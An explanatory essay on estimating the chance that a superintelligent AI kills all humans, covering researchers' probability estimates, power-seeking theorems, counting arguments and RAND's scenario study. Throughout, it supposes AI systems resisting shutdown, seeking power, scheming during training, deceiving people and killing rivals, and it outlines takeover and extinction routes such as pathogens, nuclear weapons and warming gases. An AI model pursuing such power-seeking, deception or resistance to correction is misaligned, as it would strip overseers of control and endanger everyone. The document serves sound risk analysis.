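# Evaluating the Risk That a Superintelligent AI Decides to Exterminate Humanity

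## What it would mean for a machine to decide that humans must die

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists, but AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters have for years estimated the probability that one will adopt a goal or reach a conclusion that leads to everyone's death. One of these estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI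 could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and one from their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

Hubinger offered the 10% figure as a personal opinion, without a calculation. One of his reasons, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?*, is that AI able to improve itself is arriving faster than expected. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he considers the risk from current systems low.

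Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI whom the OpenAI Foundation had just appointed to its board, gave fuller reasons the same week. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) starts from the automation of AI research. Once AI systems do all of that research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers. Christiano thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade, and the result would be superintelligence. Developers also train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and an agent trained this way may come to seek power and hide its tracks. Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the numbers "a way of stating my subjective beliefs", not the output of a model. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate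 whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving a "gut feeling" (quoted in Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

The speakers see models before the public does, which gives their opinions some weight, but their position also gives critics a reason for suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. That explanation is less plausible for Coxon, who had just quit, and some readers had the opposite suspicion about Christiano, that the board seat had softened the tone of the statement. Even sincere people with early access can be wrong about an event without precedent, and respected researchers disagree wildly. According to Scribner, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts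 the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### Five routes to extinction

Part of the disagreement comes from people imagining different events. An AI could bring about the death of everyone in at least five ways.

- The AI has a final goal hostile to humans, that is, it wants them gone for its own sake. Example: training on simulated wars leaves a system that values the elimination of people even when nothing further depends on it.
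- The AI reaches a moral conclusion that humans should not exist. Example: a system whose task is to minimise suffering reasons that a world without people would contain less of it.
- The AI removes humans as rivals or threats. Example: a system expects its operators to shut it down, or to build a competitor, and releases a lethal virus before they can.
- Humans die as a side effect of the AI's use of the Earth's resources. Example: a system covers the planet with power plants and factories until the waste heat boils the oceans.
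- The AI obeys a human order. Example: the leader of a doomsday cult tells a system to design and spread a pathogen that leaves no survivors, and it complies.

An AI reaches a conclusion about humans only if it has a hostile goal, judges on moral grounds that they should die, or decides to remove them as rivals. When people die as a side effect, the AI has reached conclusions about energy and land and given human survival too little weight to change its plan. When it obeys an order, whoever gave the order made the decision. These differences limit the evidence from asking a model whether humanity deserves to exist. The answer may reveal something about the model's moral conclusions, but a model that answers impeccably could still build factories that kill people as a side effect.

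Most researchers who fear extinction stress the removal of rivals and the side effects of resource use. Both require only an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with another goal, and not hatred of humans. AIs with very different final goals may share instrumental ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, have already seized power, literal human extinction follows in about 25% of cases. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points, killing that helps the AIs win or keep power for roughly 5, and an active wish to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing, for 4. The estimate leaves out extinction ordered by humans, because Greenblatt's definition of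 takeover excludes AIs controlled by a human group.

### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count a population under 5,000 as extinction. AI takeover means that AI systems gain effective control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment means that people are alive but no longer have a real say in their future. A takeover causes it suddenly, but gradually handing decisions to machines could also cause it, without any seizure of power. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanent disempowerment counts if the resulting future is bad enough, and people disagree about how bad that future would be.

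Greenblatt argues that an AI that takes over might leave people alive because sparing them would require very little of it. Doing so would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. A very slight motive might therefore be enough, whether training left the AI with some regard for people or other powerful parties offered it something in return for sparing them. Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that such a motive exists and a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for example because competing AIs could not accept the delay. On these estimates, humans would survive the industrial expansion in about 70% of takeovers, before some smaller adjustments. A slight motive would do little to prevent killing during the takeover itself.

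The argument depends most on the 85% figure. One commenter on the post accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10% to 15%, because a developer able to instil real concern for humans would probably have avoided the takeover in the first place. On that view, most takeovers end in extinction. Freitas Groff (2023) used historical comparisons in *AI Reference Classes* and, like the post, rated AI control of the world as much more likely than extinction, with existential risk somewhere in between.

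These differing definitions make it hard to compare estimates of p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hubinger gives a probability above 10% that all humans die because of AI within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance in 2025 that things go "really, really badly", with no deadline, according to Axios. Christiano gives 15% to an irreversible loss of control within three years, after which "most people could die". Ranking these figures by size therefore doesn't show who is most worried.

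Two people who quote 15% and 10% may agree completely or differ severalfold, depending on details missing from their estimates. If Christiano's 15% for three years continued at a constant rate, the chance of losing control within ten years would be about 42%. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives about 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. If the whole danger falls within the next three years, the same multiplication gives less than 4%. Both results are rough. Christiano endorsed neither assumption, and Greenblatt's estimate includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover, so the calculations combine probabilities with different deadlines.

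### Credence, conditional probability and severity

Probability has two common meanings. The frequentist meaning is how often something has happened in repeated observations, such as engine failures per million flights. The Bayesian meaning is a credence, or degree of belief. A 10% credence in extinction means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, observe that the Bayesian meaning dominates the study of existential risk. This is hard to avoid for an event that has never happened, because there are no past cases to count.

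A credence is subjective without being arbitrary, because Bayes' theorem fixes how evidence should change it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a laboratory result is three times as likely in a world where AI will kill everyone as in a world where it will not. Someone who starts with a 1% probability that AI will kill everyone should move to about 3%, and someone who starts at 20% should move to about 43%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. With plenty of evidence, their starting points would matter little, but evidence is scarce here, which is why Beard and colleagues call prior probabilities disproportionately important in this field.

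A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Long chains of events break down into such steps:

P(extinction by takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover, given superintelligence) × P(extinction, given takeover)

Greenblatt's 25% is only the last factor, so quoting it as the chance that AI kills everyone leaves out the other two. People also add conditions when they report estimates. Maxwell summarised Hubinger's post as a 10% chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger had written "more than 10%" and attached no condition. This matters because, if good safeguards are at all likely and would work, a 10% risk without them implies a lower risk overall.

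Risk combines probability with severity, usually by multiplying the two. Severity is constant in a study that considers only extinction, but it varies in a study of takeover. Greenblatt expected about half of all living people to die after a takeover, on average, with roughly half of those expected deaths in cases where humanity survives. Counting only extinction would leave out those deaths, and even counting every death would leave out what survivors and later generations lose if they never regain control.

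### The kinds of evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Beard and colleagues examined how researchers deal with this problem by reviewing 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to AI. They rated ten methods on rigour (how well the method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles what nobody knows), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the results help with policy and communication). The ratings are informal judgements.

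| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
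| Surveys that pool opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted pooling of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best in every respect, and the strongest are hard to apply to AI. Adapting a large-scale model works for climate change because climate scientists had already built detailed models of the atmosphere, but nobody has an equivalent for a superintelligence. A Bayesian network, which maps how each condition affects the probability of the others, needs a number for every link. Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured ways of collecting it, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds, read one another's anonymous reasons and revise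 their answers. This is sound advice, but handling opinions better doesn't add any observations of the event.

Formal models have the same problem. Two analyses of the chance that laboratory research on influenza causes a pandemic used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because they used different inputs. There is at least a record of laboratory accidents to consult, whereas a model that splits AI risk into steps has to rely on guesses for several of them.

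The other kinds of evidence are all indirect. Theoretical arguments derive what a superintelligence would do from assumptions about its goals, and scenario studies examine whether any available means could kill everyone. Experiments and incidents involve real systems, but far weaker ones, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Surveys measure what researchers believe. Forecasting tournaments recruit people with proven records, but those records are for short-range questions, and Beard and colleagues note that even the best forecasters become markedly less accurate beyond twelve months. Prediction markets are limited because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would end.

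People can only look back on a past that humanity survived, so they would find no extinction in the historical record even if it had been likely all along. Researchers call this the anthropic shadow. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, suggests partly correcting for it by counting near misses as well as disasters. For example, asteroids that pass close to the Earth help researchers estimate how often one will hit. With AI, it is difficult to decide what counts as a near miss.

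## Theoretical arguments about what a superintelligence would want

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out from general principles what one would want. Most of their arguments rest on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might want almost anything. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental goals. Together, the two claims explain how an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to kill people. Estimating how probable this is is a separate and much harder problem.

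### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent could have a great deal of that skill and still care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the decimals of pi. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

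The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. It does not imply that every goal is equally likely, or that engineers could give an AI any goal they liked. One argument for the thesis draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, and still want only to count grains of sand. Bostrom's case for the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, however. Even if some beliefs do motivate action, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.

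Instrumental convergence goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent this. Extra computing power would improve its play, so it will try to break into other machines. It also has reason to protect its goal. Similarly, an agent that loves books would resist being made to love burning them, because its future self would then destroy what it now values. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), describes such drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open the possibility that designers could counteract them.

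Bostrom lists five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or forgo resources that stronger rivals already hold. But a modest goal offers little protection. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use spare resources to count them repeatedly, since each check makes it slightly more certain of success and it has no other use for those resources.

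Bostrom writes that to an agent with such instrumental goals, people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". An AI whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with humans while that helps it calculate more of them, then destroy humans once that would help more. If so, good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how it would behave if it became much more powerful.

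### A toy version of the power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. A toy case shows how it works. An AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three: making paperclips, calculating pi or planting trees. Each of the four outcomes gets a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties practically never happen. No outcome has an advantage over the others, and each therefore has a one in four chance of carrying the highest reward. Hence:

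P(staying on is best) = 3/4

Suppose an AI can reach *n* outcomes if it stays on and only one if it is shut down, and each is equally likely to be the one it most wants. The probability that it prefers to stay on is then *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes. The AI in this example stays on because most of the outcomes it could want require it, not because it values survival for its own sake.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the reward an agent could obtain from a given position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown yields 1/2 on average, while the best of the three other outcomes yields 3/4. By this measure, staying on gives the AI more power.

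The theorems do not require independent draws. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways. If one of the outcomes is shutdown, it gets the highest reward in six of these assignments, and another outcome gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. They consider an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time and could remain in at least one state other than shutdown. For any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many reassignments make it optimal for the agent to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make shutdown optimal.

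A real AI will not choose perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency to seek power does not depend on perfect choice. In one example, the video-game character Pac-Man chooses between death by a ghost, a cherry and an apple. For every set of values that ranks death highest, swapping death's value with the cherry's gives one set that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. The result holds for any decision procedure that such swaps can redirect from death to the fruit, even if it does not find the best option, but not for one that heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

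Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are easier to redirect by changing the reward. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so it can't learn to collect items elsewhere, whatever their reward. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword three rooms away if the sword carries a larger reward than the nearby key. Turner and Tadepalli expect sufficiently advanced training to produce power-seeking agents under most reward settings, though they say parts of this inference are speculative.

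### Whether training hands out goals at random

The figure of 3/4 assumes that rewards are assigned at random, but developers do not train AI that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments are more likely than others in practice. Reward changes a network's parameters during training, but the resulting system does not necessarily want the reward or what the designers meant it to encourage. Its goals also depend on its training data and on how it generalises from them, which the theorems do not model.

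This does not guarantee safety, because training can instil the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. Still, it pursued something that had been useful in training, not an object picked at random from everything an agent could want. If the errors of more advanced systems also stay close to what their developers rewarded, counting all conceivable goals is a misleading way to predict what those systems will want.

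In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) asked how much could be predicted about an agent without knowing anything about its final goals. Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing, as a dead one would, and can also act.

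Few real choices are so clear, because nearly every action closes off some possibilities. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the others a 1/3 chance. Another lets it give any one outcome a 1/2 chance and leaves each of the others with 1/6. An agent that considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless will choose the first option, because it guarantees a perfect result. An agent that considers only one outcome worth having will choose the second, because it prefers a 1/2 chance of that outcome to a 1/3 chance. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose in every such case.

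The prediction is stronger for an agent close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would serve the agent's goals better, whatever they are. Suppose an AI values absolute power at 1, a failed attempt to get it at 0 and its present prospects at 0.3. It expects to gain from an attempt whenever its chance of success is above 30%. If it instead valued its present prospects at 0.95, its chance would have to be above 95%. The argument is therefore strongest for a single AI that is far ahead of everyone else and dissatisfied with what it can get by cooperating. It is much weaker in a world of many AIs and strong institutions, where a bid for power is risky and unlikely to win everything.

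One agent can have power without leaving others with less. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and leaves open whether aligning them will be difficult.

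### Thorstad's case against the strong version

A preference for keeping options open is a long way from a plan to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that often go by the same name:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would be a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

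Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument for existential risk depends on the claim that a superintelligence would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

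The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AI, which will then seek power. But an AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned and hardly dangerous. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human control, or value something else so highly that nothing could outweigh it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that tries to cure cancer as fast as possible and induces tumours in every living person to speed up its trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that systems with a good grasp of human morality are much less likely to do something monstrous because an instruction was badly worded.

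That objection is fair against stories about an intelligent machine that takes every order literally. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, in which a superintelligence might understand exactly what people meant and not care. A system's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it understands what people mean, but weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act.

Thorstad objects to the theorems on the grounds that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An AI devoted to helping people or saving whales would also have a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

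Thorstad then proposes a trick called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the AI can enter but never leave. If the toy case had nine such states in place of shutdown, they would make up nine of the twelve possible outcomes, and the AI would prefer Dreamland with probability 3/4. If the trick works, the danger has an easy fix. If it fails because an intelligent AI would value all nine states about equally, then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the AI would do. Defenders of the theorems can answer that developers want AI to achieve things in the outside world, so useful systems will care little about these internal states, however many there are. That answer is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about which goals training produces rather than on counting outcomes.

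Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways an agent's values could be swapped doesn't show which values it is likely to have. If a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at –100, swapping the numbers produces a robber, but this does not mean that the person had an even chance of becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more swaps that favour crime without making crime more likely. Values come from upbringing and learning, and Thorstad expects that even an imperfect AI with imperfect training would learn to prefer its own shutdown to grievous harm to humanity.

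There are two good replies. The comparison with a decent person assumes that training will give an AI something like human scruples, which is the main point in dispute. The claim about catastrophic power is also stronger than a worried person needs. Someone can assign a 5% probability to extinction because they see a modest chance that one sufficiently powerful system will seek total control, without believing that a wide range of agents probably would. Thorstad could answer that even 5% requires an argument, and the theorems do not supply one. The criticism therefore weakens confident predictions of doom but gives little support to confidence that AI will be safe.

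### The counting argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out and then criticises a broader argument based on the range of goals an AI could have. According to this argument, very few possible goals give human welfare the weight people would want. An agent that pursues almost any other goal hard enough has a reason to control everything, including the matter and energy that people need. Developers have no reliable way to give an AI one of the few safe goals, so a superintelligence will probably end up with a goal that leaves the world as bad as an empty one.

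Supporters often add that human values are fragile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that people leave things out when they write a list from memory, whereas AI that learns from examples makes different mistakes. Image generators trained on photographs of faces, for example, rarely leave out the nose. People's values also differ without catastrophe, so a range of values is safe, and a learned approximation might well fall within it.

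Grace also questions the assumption that an AI will pursue its goal without limit. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not spend that time acquiring resources to play better chess, so Omohundro's robot is dangerous only if its goal extends further into the future. Like most employees, an AI system can also work to make a supermarket chain profitable without seizing every opportunity to raise profits.

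The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the counting itself in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main target was the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that behave well during training so that they can gain power later. They pointed out that the same reasoning fails for ordinary machine learning. Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs labels ten new photographs. Only one of the 1,024 possible sets of labels is entirely correct, so judging by the count alone, a perfect score would be nearly impossible. But a network that is right 99% of the time will label all ten correctly in about nine cases out of ten. Training strongly favours some possibilities over others, so it is a mistake to treat them all as equally likely.

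One reply is to weight each possibility by how many settings of a network's parameters produce it. Simple patterns correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, and this weighting helps to explain why networks do well on photographs they weren't trained on. But it may not favour safe goals. Human welfare is harder to specify than the decimals of pi, and Bostrom thought it probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals. A critic can answer that a network trained on human writing may represent human concepts easily, so mathematical simplicity may be the wrong measure.

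The more serious reply is that motives, unlike photographs, have no labels to check against. An AI that cares about people could behave identically throughout training to one that pretends to care until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so a model's success on new photographs is only partly reassuring about motives. Grace concedes that if training does produce such a pretender, its real goal could be almost anything. Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals does not give a probability of doom, but their objection does not rule out that training favours dangerous goals for other reasons.

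### Moral reasoning that ends in extinction

An AI might also decide to kill people because it is trying to do what is right. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. This sounds reassuring if better moral thinking leads to conclusions humans would welcome.

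The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's essay *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017) describes a fully aligned superintelligence that comes to accept anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. It respects human interests and the values people gave it, and humans recognise it as a better moral thinker than themselves. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds far more suffering and frustration than people had noticed, so much that biological creatures almost never have lives with a positive or even neutral balance. In Metzinger's scenario, people fail to see this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a deep urge to go on living whatever their lives are like. The superintelligence also reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on the planet, and decides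 to act on that conclusion out of kindness.

Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. It shows that successfully aligning an AI, as many people understand the term, would not logically rule out human extinction. The AI could cause extinction without killing anyone. If it prevented all further births, the last human would die within about 120 years. To justify killing people who are already alive, it would need an additional argument, such as the view that only reducing suffering matters.

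The argument for ending humanity to prevent suffering has several weak points. An AI able to transform medicine and the economy could make lives better, so the balance of suffering in past lives is a poor reason to prevent future ones. Most people say they are glad to be alive. The AI could dismiss this only by treating their testimony as biased, and then nothing they said could correct its conclusion. Even if the AI were right about their welfare, it might be obliged to respect their choices rather than decide for them. A superintelligence would presumably know these objections, but whether it accepted them would depend on its initial moral views, how it revised them and, if there are moral truths, what those truths are.

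In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask whether an AI that can reason about ethics would keep a lethal goal. They argue that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two incompatible senses. To escape human control, the AI must have general intelligence, the ability to think about anything people can think about, but the orthogonality thesis holds only if intelligence is merely skill at finding means to a given end. People can ask whether their ends are worth pursuing, and an AI with general intelligence could too. It might notice that turning the planet into paperclips is pointless and wrong. If it cannot consider the question, Müller and Cannon doubt that it has the kind of intelligence needed to escape human control. They still accept that a narrower AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

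The best reply is that an AI could consider a moral question without being motivated by the answer. A historian can explain a religion in detail without believing any of it, and an AI might predict every moral judgement people would make and use the predictions to manipulate them. If an AI whose goal was to make paperclips asked whether they were worth making, it would judge by the standard it has, which is the number of paperclips. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who plans his life sensibly except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Even if every fully rational being would act morally, an AI could be extremely capable without being fully rational.

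Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, and if a general intelligence would inevitably understand them. Philosophers have disagreed about both claims for centuries. Even if both are true, humanity would be safe only if those moral truths were favourable to its survival. Ethical reflection could lead an AI to abandon a lethal goal or, as in Metzinger's scenario, lead a benevolent AI to adopt one.

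### Why the arguments do not produce a number

The result of the toy case depends heavily on the assumed distribution of goals. Suppose developers make shutdown more attractive, so that its reward falls evenly between 0 and 2 while the other three still fall evenly between 0 and 1. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1 and is therefore the highest. The other half of the time, all four rewards have the same distribution, so shutdown is best in one case out of four. Overall, shutdown is best with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8, and staying on with probability 3/8. If instead every reward keeps its original range but the AI values paperclips, pi and trees equally, so that the three share a single draw, staying on is best with probability 1/2.

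The mathematics is sound in each version, but the answers differ because the assumptions about goals differ. Estimates of extinction risk also depend on such assumptions, and nobody knows which distribution of goals to assume. There is good theoretical reason to take the possibility of extinction seriously, since great intelligence does not guarantee concern for people and many goals would give an AI a reason to resist control. Turning those arguments into a probability also requires a judgement about which goals training will produce.

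## Scenario studies of whether an AI could and would kill everyone

If training produces a superintelligence with a reason to get rid of people, whether humanity dies out depends on whether the AI could kill everyone, including people in remote places, and whether it would do so once it was in control. National security analysts have studied the first question, mostly by looking at physical limits. AI safety researchers have argued about the second, mostly by looking at the AI's motives and what it would gain or lose.

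### How RAND tested whether it is possible

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND Corporation report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines whether an AI could kill everyone. According to Vermeer's article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They assumed that an AI wanted everyone dead and asked only whether it could succeed. Neither the collapse of civilisation nor the death of billions counted as success.

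One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not confirm it, because the team might not have considered every scenario. The study also assumes the motive, so it cannot estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and climate manipulation

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction through nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). One of their two reasons was that strict safeguards in command systems prevent AI "at present" from causing the use of nuclear weapons. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that they also said this could change if governments bring AI models into the chain of decisions, or if a model gains unauthorised access.

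The other reason is that even if every safeguard failed, there are probably too few warheads to kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 in total, and Vermeer wrote that if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the blasts to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. A cleverer AI might get past the safeguards, but it would still have to build many more weapons to kill everyone.

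A study in *The Lancet* of 17 global threats to health named nuclear war and malicious use of AI among those that could end humanity by 2100, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). This contradicts RAND's assessment of nuclear war only if "end humanity" means that nobody survives.

The RAND team could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out. Vermeer thinks a designed pandemic could probably come far closer to killing everyone than any natural plague has. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An AI would then have to find and kill these people while its power supply and data centres were failing for lack of staff. In the RAND scenario, as ABC News noted, humans oversee and carry out the attack, so it is partly a study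 of what people could do with AI's help.

Of the scenarios RAND studied, climate manipulation is the clearest case for the physical possibility of extinction, and also the one in which AI's role is hardest to see. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they wrote that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide both the factories and the warming from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

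### Killing nearly everyone and killing everyone

RAND's conclusions depend heavily on how many survivors humanity would need to avoid extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.1 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 810 million |
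| 99% | 81 million |
| 99.99% | 810,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Some studies start using the word "extinction" at roughly the level in the last row. A catastrophe can be worse than any in history and still leave thousands of times as many survivors as that.

Geography may matter more than greater lethality in the last step of the table. A disease that killed everyone it infected would not kill people on an island it never reached. But 5,000 survivors scattered across the world in twos and threes might never meet, in which case their families would die out. The RAND team also warned that a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Extinction could then come decades after the attack, from a drought or an epidemic that humanity would easily survive today.

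Combining methods would also make extinction more likely, because no single method would need to reach everyone. The team acknowledged that a capable attacker might do this, so considering each scenario alone overstates how hard extinction would be.

### The four capabilities

According to the RAND team, an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

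- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already observed systems that can scheme and deceive.

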